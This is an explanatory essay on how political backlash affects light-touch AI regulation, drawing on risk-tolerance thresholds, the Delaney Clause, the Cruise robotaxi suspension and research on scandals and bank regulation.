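# Political backlash and the durability of light-touch AI regulation

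## What light-touch regulation is and who decides how much harm is acceptable

Light-touch regulation lets a product reach the public without prior approval. The government relies instead on voluntary commitments by the makers, existing laws, or penalties after someone gets hurt. For example, a company can sell a new stepladder without asking any government office, but it can be sued if the rungs break. By contrast, the maker of a prescription drug has to show a regulator that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. Writers on technology policy also call the light-touch arrangement "permissive", and they use "regime" for the whole set of rules and habits around a product, including unwritten ones.

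Any light-touch regime involves a judgement about how much harm to accept. Harm tolerance is the amount of expected harm a decision-maker accepts before restricting an activity, and expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles per hour on a residential street instead of 20 accepts some extra injuries in exchange for quicker journeys, even if the council never described the choice that way. Expected harm is a blunt measure. An activity that injures ten people every year and an activity with a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of injuring a thousand both have an expected harm of ten injuries a year, but an event that injured a thousand people would probably get much more news coverage.

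The harm tolerance that counts is that of whoever makes the decision. Elected officials often pass the decision to a delegated regulator, which is an agency, commission or licensed private verifier that they empower to set or enforce rules. For example, a city council adopts a food code, and health inspectors decide which kitchens are dirty enough to close. Between inspections, only the restaurant owner's tolerance applies. Light-touch regulation leaves companies to make that judgment for longer. When nobody outside the company sees a product before release, the company makes the first decision about acceptable harm. Regulators and courts make a later one, and elected officials keep the power to take the whole decision back.

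A reversal is a shift from permissive to restrictive rules within months. Schools do this regularly. For example, a school lets pupils carry phones, a video of a corridor fight spreads, and the head bans phones before the end of term. Governments can make an executive reversal by order, like the head's ban, or a legislative reversal by statute, as if the school board had voted the ban into its rules. Orders are faster to issue and easier to cancel than statutes.

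A reversal is one part of the backlash cycle, in which permissive rules are followed by visible harm, public anger, strict new rules and later loosening. Suppose a town lets dogs run loose in its park. A dog bites a child, parents fill the next council meeting, and the council requires every dog to be on a leash. Two summers later, after steady complaints from owners, it fences off a corner where dogs can run free, which leaves the rules looser than they were after the bite but stricter than they were at the start.

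### Why elected officials hand the decision over

When legislators delegate, the reason they give most readily is that they lack knowledge. The gap is wider than usual in AI because the companies that officials would regulate hold much of the knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, uses this gap to explain California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Under SB 53, companies design their own risk-management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are responsible for checking the companies' claims.

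Legislatures also move slowly, and a statute that fixes technical details may be out of date before it takes effect. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks locking in rules that do not work, and acting late leaves people exposed. The usual response is a general statute whose details a regulator can keep revising. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by technological change, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Obsolescence is a standard argument for delegating details to a regulator, but Johnson cited it while explaining why Congress had no consensus on any law.

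The remaining reason legislators delegate is to shift blame, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect because few would admit to it. If inspectors miss a filthy kitchen and people fall ill, a council member can summon the chief inspector to a hearing and express the same outrage as voters. The political scientist Morris Fiorina made a version of this argument in the early 1980s, saying that legislators can take credit for acting on a problem while an agency receives the complaints about the costs. If this is right, delegation lets elected officials accept a permissive regime for years without ever defending the harm it allows, so they have nothing to retract when the harm becomes visible.

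### The forms delegation takes in AI

The least conspicuous form of light-touch regulation is agencies and prosecutors applying existing law. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize existing federal crimes, including computer intrusion and wire fraud, when the offender uses AI. Courts settle many of the remaining questions. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, predicted in CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy* that lawsuits would settle who is liable for AI security failures. She did not welcome this, because a precedent fits the facts of one case, and the cases that reach court tend to have ugly facts.

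Voluntary arrangements with developers are the form that has grown fastest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release by agreement with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida that wants to keep the arrangement voluntary. This is delegation only in a loose sense, because the testers can warn, but under the agreements the company still decides whether to release.

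So far, private verifiers exist mainly in bills. They resemble the garages that states license to carry out annual vehicle inspections, where the government writes the standard and a private business inspects the cars. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that two of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations. The third, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

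The choice of who does the checking is separate from the choice of how strict the rules are, so private verification is not necessarily light-touch. MONITOR, for example, would combine it with a licensing system in which no advanced model could go on sale without approval.

### Three jurisdictions in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute governing frontier models. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, but it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors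 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing. States have gone further. California's SB 53 legally requires disclosure, and Ziosi counts similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. None of this is a formal system of prior approval, so the American regime is still permissive on paper.

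The European Union, by contrast, began with a comprehensive statute. The AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk and general-purpose models according to capability. The EU amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025). The amendment postponed the duties on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, the transparency rules and the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Parliament presented the changes as simplification that left the main provisions alone. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and judged the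 changes "more cosmetic than real", a way to gain time.

In a 2023 white paper, the United Kingdom's government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply a common set of principles within their own fields, and it declined to create a single AI regulator. Later that year it founded what is now the AI Security Institute, a research body rather than a licensing authority, which tests frontier models in simulated environments. Andrew Strait of the institute said at a Dublin conference in June 2026 that cyberattacks used to require money, time and expertise but now, in some cases, need very little human input (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*).

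### What the disagreement is about

*The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025), by Darrell West, argues that backlash against a new technology builds gradually, though people often cite him for the bolder claim that the first large scandal will sweep permissive AI rules away. In his account, advocates promote the technology, problems accumulate, people document and publicize them, and at some point the public demands that government step in. West says this happened with cars, television and the internet. For AI, he cites a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns, and notes that worry crosses party lines. The survey is weaker support than it looks, since it is easy to express concern, and doing so does not show that anyone would change a vote over it.

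West does not specify how large a scandal has to be, and size may not be what matters most. Simon MacDougall, who moderated the Dublin panel, observed that the biggest event is not always the one that produces regulation. Timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter. Gill Whitehead of Oxford, on the same panel, said society has "very low tolerance" for harm to children.

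Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute takes the opposite view in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (May 2026). Some Trump officials had begun to talk of regulating AI like drugs, a shift Londono called "textbook overcorrection". Models had become better at finding software flaws, but Londono argued that improvement alone was no reason to abandon the light-touch policy. In Londono's view, existing tools such as CAISI's voluntary testing could handle the new risks without rigid rules that might stifle the technology before anyone understood its benefits. Londono also warned that an administration that tightens regulation now will probably tighten it further when stronger models arrive.

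These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. West forecasts a backlash, while Londono mostly gives advice in response to a permissive regime that was already giving way. Someone could accept both, expecting a backlash and regretting it. West and Londono do disagree about the internet. West treats it as one more technology whose accumulating problems brought calls for intervention, while Londono treats it as proof that a hands-off policy can last for decades and bring benefits, in online commerce and small businesses, that no lawmaker foresaw. The internet can support both arguments because a permissive regime can last for years despite calls for intervention.

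Much also depends on what "durable" means. It can mean that nobody repeals or amends the statute or order. It can mean that, in practice, companies continue to release products without asking permission. Or it can mean that a firm planning a product today can tell what the rules will be when the product is ready.

US practice departed from written policy within two weeks. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June 2026, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that this and later government sign-offs had left the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a progressive opponent of the administration, so its description is partisan, but the dates are a matter of record and the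 order was not amended. Roughly the opposite has happened in Europe, where a strict statute remains but its heaviest duties have been postponed.

Companies can be unable to rely on light-touch rules even when the rules' text and application stay the same. The administration completed its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Liability is just as hard to plan for, and a company that needs no permission to release a model may still be unable to predict what the release will cost. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its public offering of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, a risk that Duball connected to uncertainty about which laws apply to chatbots.

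## Why regulators and elected officials accept different amounts of harm

A company planning under light-touch rules has to guess how much harm regulators and elected officials will each accept. Regulators often publish their limit as a number, but elected officials almost never do, and outsiders mostly learn what those officials will accept from how they react when something goes wrong.

### Tolerances written as numbers

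*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable" and usually does not intervene unless a practicable precaution is available. Between the upper limit and 1 in a million, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, and whoever creates it has to keep it as low as is reasonably practicable.

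HSE sets a separate limit for disasters. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure is partly political, because HSE derived it from the risk at a group of installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals limit risk relative to what people living near a plant already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying from cancer. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the accident goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year.

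Regulators must also decide how much a precaution may cost, and many use the value of a statistical life to do so. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure therefore reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. HSE's equivalent in 2001 was about £1 million, and it uses higher values for kinds of death that people especially dread.

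Suppose a consumer product spreads quickly and kills one in a million of its users each year, the upper limit of the risk that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls "broadly acceptable."

| Users | Expected deaths a year | Average time between deaths | Value of preventing them all | Value per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 5 weeks | $142 million | $14.20 |
| 100 million | 100 | 4 days | $1.42 billion | $14.20 |
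| 1 billion | 1,000 | 9 hours | $14.2 billion | $14.20 |

A regulator using these tools would treat the top and bottom rows the same way, because in both the rate is 1 in a million and a complete fix is worth making if it costs less than $14.20 per user per year. But the number of victims whom a newspaper could name grows a hundredfold, from ten a year to 1,000, or nearly three a day.

It may also be hard to tell which deaths the product caused. HSE puts the background risk of death at roughly 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so about ten million of the billion users would die each year anyway. An extra thousand would not show up in mortality statistics. The public would hear about the harm through individual cases, some of which would be coincidences.

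HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most industries do much better and partly because public concern usually forces action first. In the late 1990s, for example, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning from gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, or some 38 people in a population of about 57 million. That risk was below HSE's "broadly acceptable" line, but the public remained concerned because some of the dead were tenants, often young, whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, even though the risk was below its own line.

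### How elected officials count the same deaths

In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Ministers asked for proposals to license companies that run adventure activities. The consultation document pointed out that the historic risk of death was low, and that formal licensing was normally for hazards such as explosives, nuclear installations and asbestos. The public still wanted licensing, and the regulations came into force in April 1996. The Health and Safety Executive's explanation was that society expects a very high standard of care from organizations that take young people on challenging activities.

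Blame is part of the explanation for cases like this. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to equivalent gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. A minister who leaves a permissive rule alone and turns out to be right gets very little credit. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though it estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

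Another reason is that people respond more to individuals than to statistics. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money to save one little girl who needs an operation, but will barely notice if a cut in hospital funding causes a few more preventable deaths. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for a survey and then asked for donations. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. But a 2016 meta-analysis of such experiments found only a very small average effect, and a large replication published in 2023 found none.

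The political examples are more persuasive than the experiments. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the response in 1937 after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The press at first played the story down as one about Black patients in the South. Then the agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died, and Congress soon gave the FDA power to keep unsafe drugs off the market. The death toll was much the same before and after the photographs, so it matters who the identifiable victim is, and officials can choose whom to show.

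The benefits of a permissive rule are less visible than its harms. Someone who dies because a useful drug arrived two years late usually never knew the drug existed. This can change if the people waiting are organized and know what they are waiting for, as with AIDS patients in the 1980s. Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when Congress or national newspapers took an interest in them. Elected officials can therefore weigh forgone benefits heavily, but only if someone complains about the loss.

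Some of the gap between regulators and politicians is bias, and some is a difference in values. An average risk figure doesn't show who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it, or whether someone was cutting corners. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an older person, and if voters care about such differences, an official who ignores them is overlooking something relevant. Bias is a reason to delegate a decision to regulators, but a difference in values is a reason not to.

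### The economic case for delegating

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) uses a formal model to compare decisions by elected and unelected officials who differ only in their goals. The politician wants results good enough to win the next election, while the bureaucrat wants to look as talented as possible to professional peers and future employers. In this model, bureaucrats are the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, and for tasks where it is uncertain whether the policymaker has the necessary ability. The case for delegating decisions about who gains and who loses is ambiguous, but politicians prefer to keep them regardless. An earlier version of the paper added that bureaucrats do better where short-term thinking is a danger or vested interests have a lot at stake.

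Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). In their model, an official chooses between two actions. The public believes one of them is right, but the official knows which one actually is. Most officials, but not all, want what is good for the public. Every official gets some satisfaction (G) from taking the action they favor and some (R) from holding office. They serve one term and can win a second, which they discount by a factor β.

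Suppose an official favors an unpopular action. Taking it yields G + R now, where G is the value of doing what the official thinks is right and R is the value of holding office, but it loses the election. Taking the popular action yields only R now, but it wins a second term worth β(G + R), where β discounts future benefits. The official therefore panders whenever β(G + R) is greater than G. If G and R are both 1 and β is 0.9, pandering is worth 2.8 and the unpopular action is worth 2, so even a well-meaning official panders.

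Whether pandering is bad depends on how often the public is right. Suppose the popular action is correct 60 percent of the time and 80 percent of officials share the public's interests. A politician who panders then makes the right choice 60 percent of the time, while an official who never faces an election makes it 80 percent of the time. If the public were right 90 percent of the time, it would do better with the panderer. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are most useful when voters know little about the question, when learning more is difficult, and when it takes a long time to see whether a decision was good. They add that these officials should have less discretion than elected ones, because voters can't remove the bad ones.

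Setting tolerable risk for a new technology seems to meet all of Alesina and Tabellini's conditions for delegating a decision to regulators, at least at first. A scandal then gives voters quick feedback, but only about the harms. Deciding how much extra risk to children to accept for adults' convenience is much less technical, so by their account the case for delegating it is weaker.

Neither model implies that the unelected official will accept more harm. Both imply only that the official will pay less attention to public opinion, and an official who does that may end up on either side of it. (Other theorists have modeled politicians who overshoot when they tighten rules, which bears on how long a regime lasts.)

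### Congress's zero tolerance for carcinogens

In 1958, the US Congress set the acceptable cancer risk from food additives at zero. The Delaney Clause, which Representative James Delaney of New York attached to that year's law on food additives, barred the FDA from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the amount or the risk. Congress extended the rule to color additives in 1960.

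A zero limit became harder to maintain as chemists learned to detect smaller traces and identified more carcinogens. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after it caused bladder tumors in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Legislators had refused to accept any risk from additives in general, but they accepted this one once their constituents could see what they would lose.

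The agencies had less room to make exceptions. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk to people at 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one, and relied on the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1987, in *Public Citizen v. Young*. The judges accepted that the risks were trivial but held that Congress had left no exception for them.

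The Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar for traces of pesticide in processed food. It had a decent argument, set out in a 1987 National Research Council report. A zero limit kept new pesticides with a tiny cancer risk off the market, while more dangerous ones that regulators had approved years earlier stayed in use. In 1988 the agency announced that it would tolerate negligible risks. Another appeals court struck down that policy in 1992, in *Les v. Reilly*.

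By then, enforcing the clause would have meant withdrawing dozens of pesticides, which alarmed farmers and food companies. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and replaced the zero-risk standard for them with a "reasonable certainty of no harm", and no House member voted against the change. The new law also required an extra safety margin for infants and children, which probably helped it pass because legislators could describe a vote to loosen one rule as a vote to protect children.

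Other additives are still subject to the zero-risk standard. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, citing the Delaney Clause, while saying that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

### Regulators stricter than their politicians

The Delaney case fits the common view that experts accept small risks and elected officials do not, but in many other cases elected officials accept risks that experts would not.

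Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, from 1996 to 1999. In May 1998 the commission published a paper asking whether it should regulate privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The paper only requested comment, but the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, issued a joint statement of "grave concerns" the same day with Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Arthur Levitt of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That autumn Congress barred Born's commission from making new rules on the subject for six months, even though Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, had just needed a rescue. Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation in 2000, after Born had left, and reversed itself in 2010, after the financial crisis.

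Greenspan and Levitt were unelected regulators too, so the particular job of Born's commission may have set her apart as much as being unelected did.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, saying the company had no legal basis for using personal data to train ChatGPT and no check on users' ages. OpenAI cut off access in Italy. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the authority's order disproportionate. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to opt out of training and an age check. A privacy regulator's job is to enforce privacy law, while ministers also have to consider people who want to use the product.

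Drug regulation shows the pattern over a longer period. According to Reason, FDA officials worry both about approving drugs that turn out to be dangerous, like the painkiller Vioxx, and about being criticized for delaying promising cancer drugs. Legislators have often thought the agency worries too much about approving dangerous drugs. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets people with life-threatening illnesses take some experimental drugs without the FDA's permission.

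The most detailed complaint about an overcautious regulator comes from Britain. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister, Fingleton (2025) traced how the Office for Nuclear Regulation turned HSE's 1-in-a-million line into a radiation target. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that each sievert adds a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer, so the line works out to 0.02 millisieverts a year for someone living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

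In principle, inspectors use the target only to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treated it as a goal. The office also lowered some of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Fingleton attributes this to a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success", which is much the same asymmetry that Weaver saw in politicians.

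The review recommended that the government define tolerable risk and that regulators apply the definition, on the grounds that it depends on how society values benefits and risks. The UK government largely agreed in March 2026. It called the 0.02 target "overly conservative" and promised an expert panel that would report by June. The Chancellor also wrote to nuclear organizations asking how they intended to increase their risk appetite within the law, according to evidence given to a UK Parliament committee. None of these parties is neutral, since the government commissioned the review to build reactors faster. Ministers can also ask for more risk more easily when there has been no recent accident.

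Whether politicians find regulators too strict or too lax may depend largely on how visible a product's harms are. When its benefits are visible and its harms are still hypothetical, politicians tend to find regulators too strict. Once there are victims, they are more likely to find regulators too lax. If so, politicians' tolerance for harm varies more than regulators' does, and their permissiveness today is a poor guide to how they will act later.

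### Elections and bank regulators

The delegation models assume that unelected officials are insulated from elections. Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, tested something close to this assumption. Macroprudential rules are meant to protect the financial system as a whole, for example by setting how much capital banks must hold against mortgages. They are a good test because they require officials to restrain lending in good times, when borrowers and banks are happy and the danger still seems remote.

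Müller compared quarterly rule changes around 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014 with those in other quarters of the same country and year, which rules out many other explanations. Regulators were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit as an election approached, particularly when credit and the economy were booming. They did not loosen the rules. The effect was stronger before close elections, and in countries with weaker political institutions or closer links between regulators and politicians.

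Müller found that independent central banks resisted election pressure when setting interest rates, but their independence did not seem to protect macroprudential policy. The pressure appeared to come from voters rather than bank lobbying, since the electoral cycle was strongest for the rules that ordinary borrowers notice. Müller also found no sign that regulators caught up after the vote, which would mean that elections leave policy permanently looser, though the evidence on this was only suggestive.

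Müller's main results held up in two other databases of rule changes, but these databases agree poorly with one another. The study also concerns bank lending, where voters dislike restrictions. Where voters fear a product, the same pressure might make a regulator stricter before an election, but the study does not show whether it would. Still, the study makes it harder to believe that independence alone protects a regulator's published tolerance for harm from politics.

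### Cruise and the San Francisco robotaxis

Several of these officials dealt with robotaxis in San Francisco at the same time. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. The cars used San Francisco's streets, but the city had no veto.

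By the summer of 2023, General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo were already giving free driverless rides in San Francisco and wanted to charge fares around the clock. In May, city transportation officials told the state that the technology was "not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment", Transport Topics reported. The president of the police officers' union also sent a warning. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) postponed its vote on the request twice. The fire chief, Jeannine Nicholson, counted 55 incidents since January in which the cars had stopped in the street, driven erratically or got in the way of emergency crews, according to Local News Matters (2023).

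On 10 August the CPUC approved both Waymo and Cruise by three votes to one. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which covers Waymo, says the company met the requirements of an earlier decision and submitted a complete passenger safety plan. It sets no equivalent of HSE's 1 in a million risk threshold. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favor, said that regulators "do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed that the technology could make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted against because she wanted a delay until the companies explained how they would keep cars out of emergency scenes. Mission Local (2023) pointed out that Reynolds had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and did not step aside. His past work for Cruise is a less flattering possible explanation for his vote than a higher tolerance for harm, though it does not explain the other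 two votes in favor.

The city asked the CPUC to suspend both approvals, claiming it would otherwise suffer "serious harm", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Then on 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

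On 24 October, 75 days after the vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and indefinitely. CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported that one of the legal grounds was that the vehicles were not safe for the public. The DMV also said that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision, according to KQED. The city attorney, David Chiu, applauded the suspension and again called on the CPUC to reverse its approvals. Waymo kept its permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

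The DMV had itself been permissive, and its reversal applied only to Cruise. A single injury could hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the crash rate by much, but it did reduce the DMV's trust in Cruise. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own accidents has little besides that trust to rely on. A firm that plans only around the published safety standard would miss the risk of losing it.

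The rules have since moved in both directions. A new law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic law and requires companies to keep cars out of emergency zones (Asperin, June 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Senate Bill 1246 penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fines go up to $10,000, and companies will have to provide stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). Both laws address the fire chief's 2023 complaint. A robotaxi stalled in front of a fire engine is easy to film and to blame on someone, but such incidents probably account for a small share of the harm the cars could do.

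California's DMV has been busier and harder to predict. In 2026 it wrote rules that let companies apply to run driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union sued to block the rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order came after Waymo's cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

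## How a scandal changes what voters want and what legislators will block

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend Cruise's permits on its own authority, but legislators who want stricter rules have to get a bill past several veto points, where someone can stop it. In the US Congress these include a second chamber, a presidential veto and the Senate filibuster, which lets 41 of 100 senators hold up most bills. A company that likes the existing rules needs to block the bill at only one of these points, and it can usually find a few legislators who will help. A scandal can lead to a statute if it makes those legislators afraid to help.

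### From a harm to a vote

The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee describe roughly this sequence in an interview about their book *Billionaire Backlash* (Grossmann 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*). A company causes harm or breaks a rule, and someone reveals it. People blame the company, get angry, and start to care about the issue. Legislators who had been blocking new rules then find it politically damaging to continue.

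The sequence can break at any point. If nobody reveals a harm, or nobody can show that a company was responsible, there is no scandal. For example, much of the blame for the Cruise collision might have stayed with the human driver if the robotaxi had simply stopped. Anger matters because angry people want to correct an injustice and look less for information that might change their minds.

Political scientists call the weight a person gives an issue its salience, and it can matter more than the number of people on each side. Suppose a legislator won the last election by 3,000 votes and is blocking a rule that 70 percent of constituents want. If only 500 of the legislator's voters would switch to the opponent over it, the margin shrinks by 1,000 and the legislator still wins. If a scandal raises that number to 2,000, the margin shrinks by 4,000 and the legislator loses, even though support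 for the rule is still 70 percent.

In April 2010, Senate Republicans dropped their filibuster of the Dodd-Frank financial reform within days of a hearing on emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged a deal the bank was selling to clients. *A right good scandal* (2026), Prospect's review of Culpepper and Lee's book, quotes their view that nobody in Congress changed their mind about the substance: "What changed was the political cost to Republicans of opposing the bill."

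In *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'* (Gultasli), Culpepper says that outrage alone does not produce legislation. Someone who has worked on the problem for years also has to tell politicians what to pass while they are still worried.

### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, striking event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. John Kingdon, who popularized the idea in 1984, applied the term loosely to crises and disasters, but also to symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in 1998. He required the event to be sudden and relatively uncommon, and people must be able to reasonably call it harmful or see it as a sign of greater harm to come. The harm must also fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of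 the event at the same time.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, drop Birkland's last two requirements. They argue that what matters is whether an event fixes public attention on a problem in a way that elites have trouble controlling. Birkland's list would exclude the 2008 financial crisis, because its harms were widespread and Goldman Sachs knew that the market was sinking well before the public did. Similarly, an AI developer might discover months before anyone else that criminals had used its model. The eventual news story could be a focusing event under the wider definition, but not under Birkland's.

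Culpepper and his coauthors' wider definition describes focusing events partly by their effects, as events that shape public views and push an issue onto the agenda, so we should expect such events to have those effects. Birkland's criteria are easier to check before anyone knows what the legislature will do.

### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether reading about a scandal changes what people want from regulators. In early 2020, they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States about their backgrounds and existing opinions. In a second wave that spring, 17,474 of them each read one of eight articles that the researchers based on real news coverage.

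Five of the articles described a scandal at a large bank in the reader's own country, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or Deutsche Bank in Germany. One described only the scandal. The others added comments from a left-wing party, comments from a right-wing party, an account of how banks had captured their regulators, or the experience of one victim. A comparison group read about an ordinary retailer, such as Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements, such as that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

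All five scandal articles raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, a small effect equal to 13 to 17 percent of a standard deviation. For comparison, people who trusted big banks one step less on a nine-point scale supported regulation about 0.16 points more. The differences between the five articles were too small to distinguish from chance. Lee told Grossmann that he had expected the victim's story to work much better than the others. It did not, which fits the weak results of the experiments on identifiable victims.

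The scandal articles had a clear effect in Australia, France, Germany and the United States. The estimates for Switzerland and the United Kingdom were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

In the third wave, between August and October 2020, the researchers repeated the test with a different bank in each country and only the article about captured regulators. The pooled effect was 0.06 points, about half the earlier size. Readers in Australia, France and the United Kingdom moved by 0.09 or 0.10 points, while readers in Germany, Switzerland and the United States did not move detectably. The researchers report that the results matched in four of the six countries, but they apparently count Switzerland as the fourth because they found no detectable effect there in either test.

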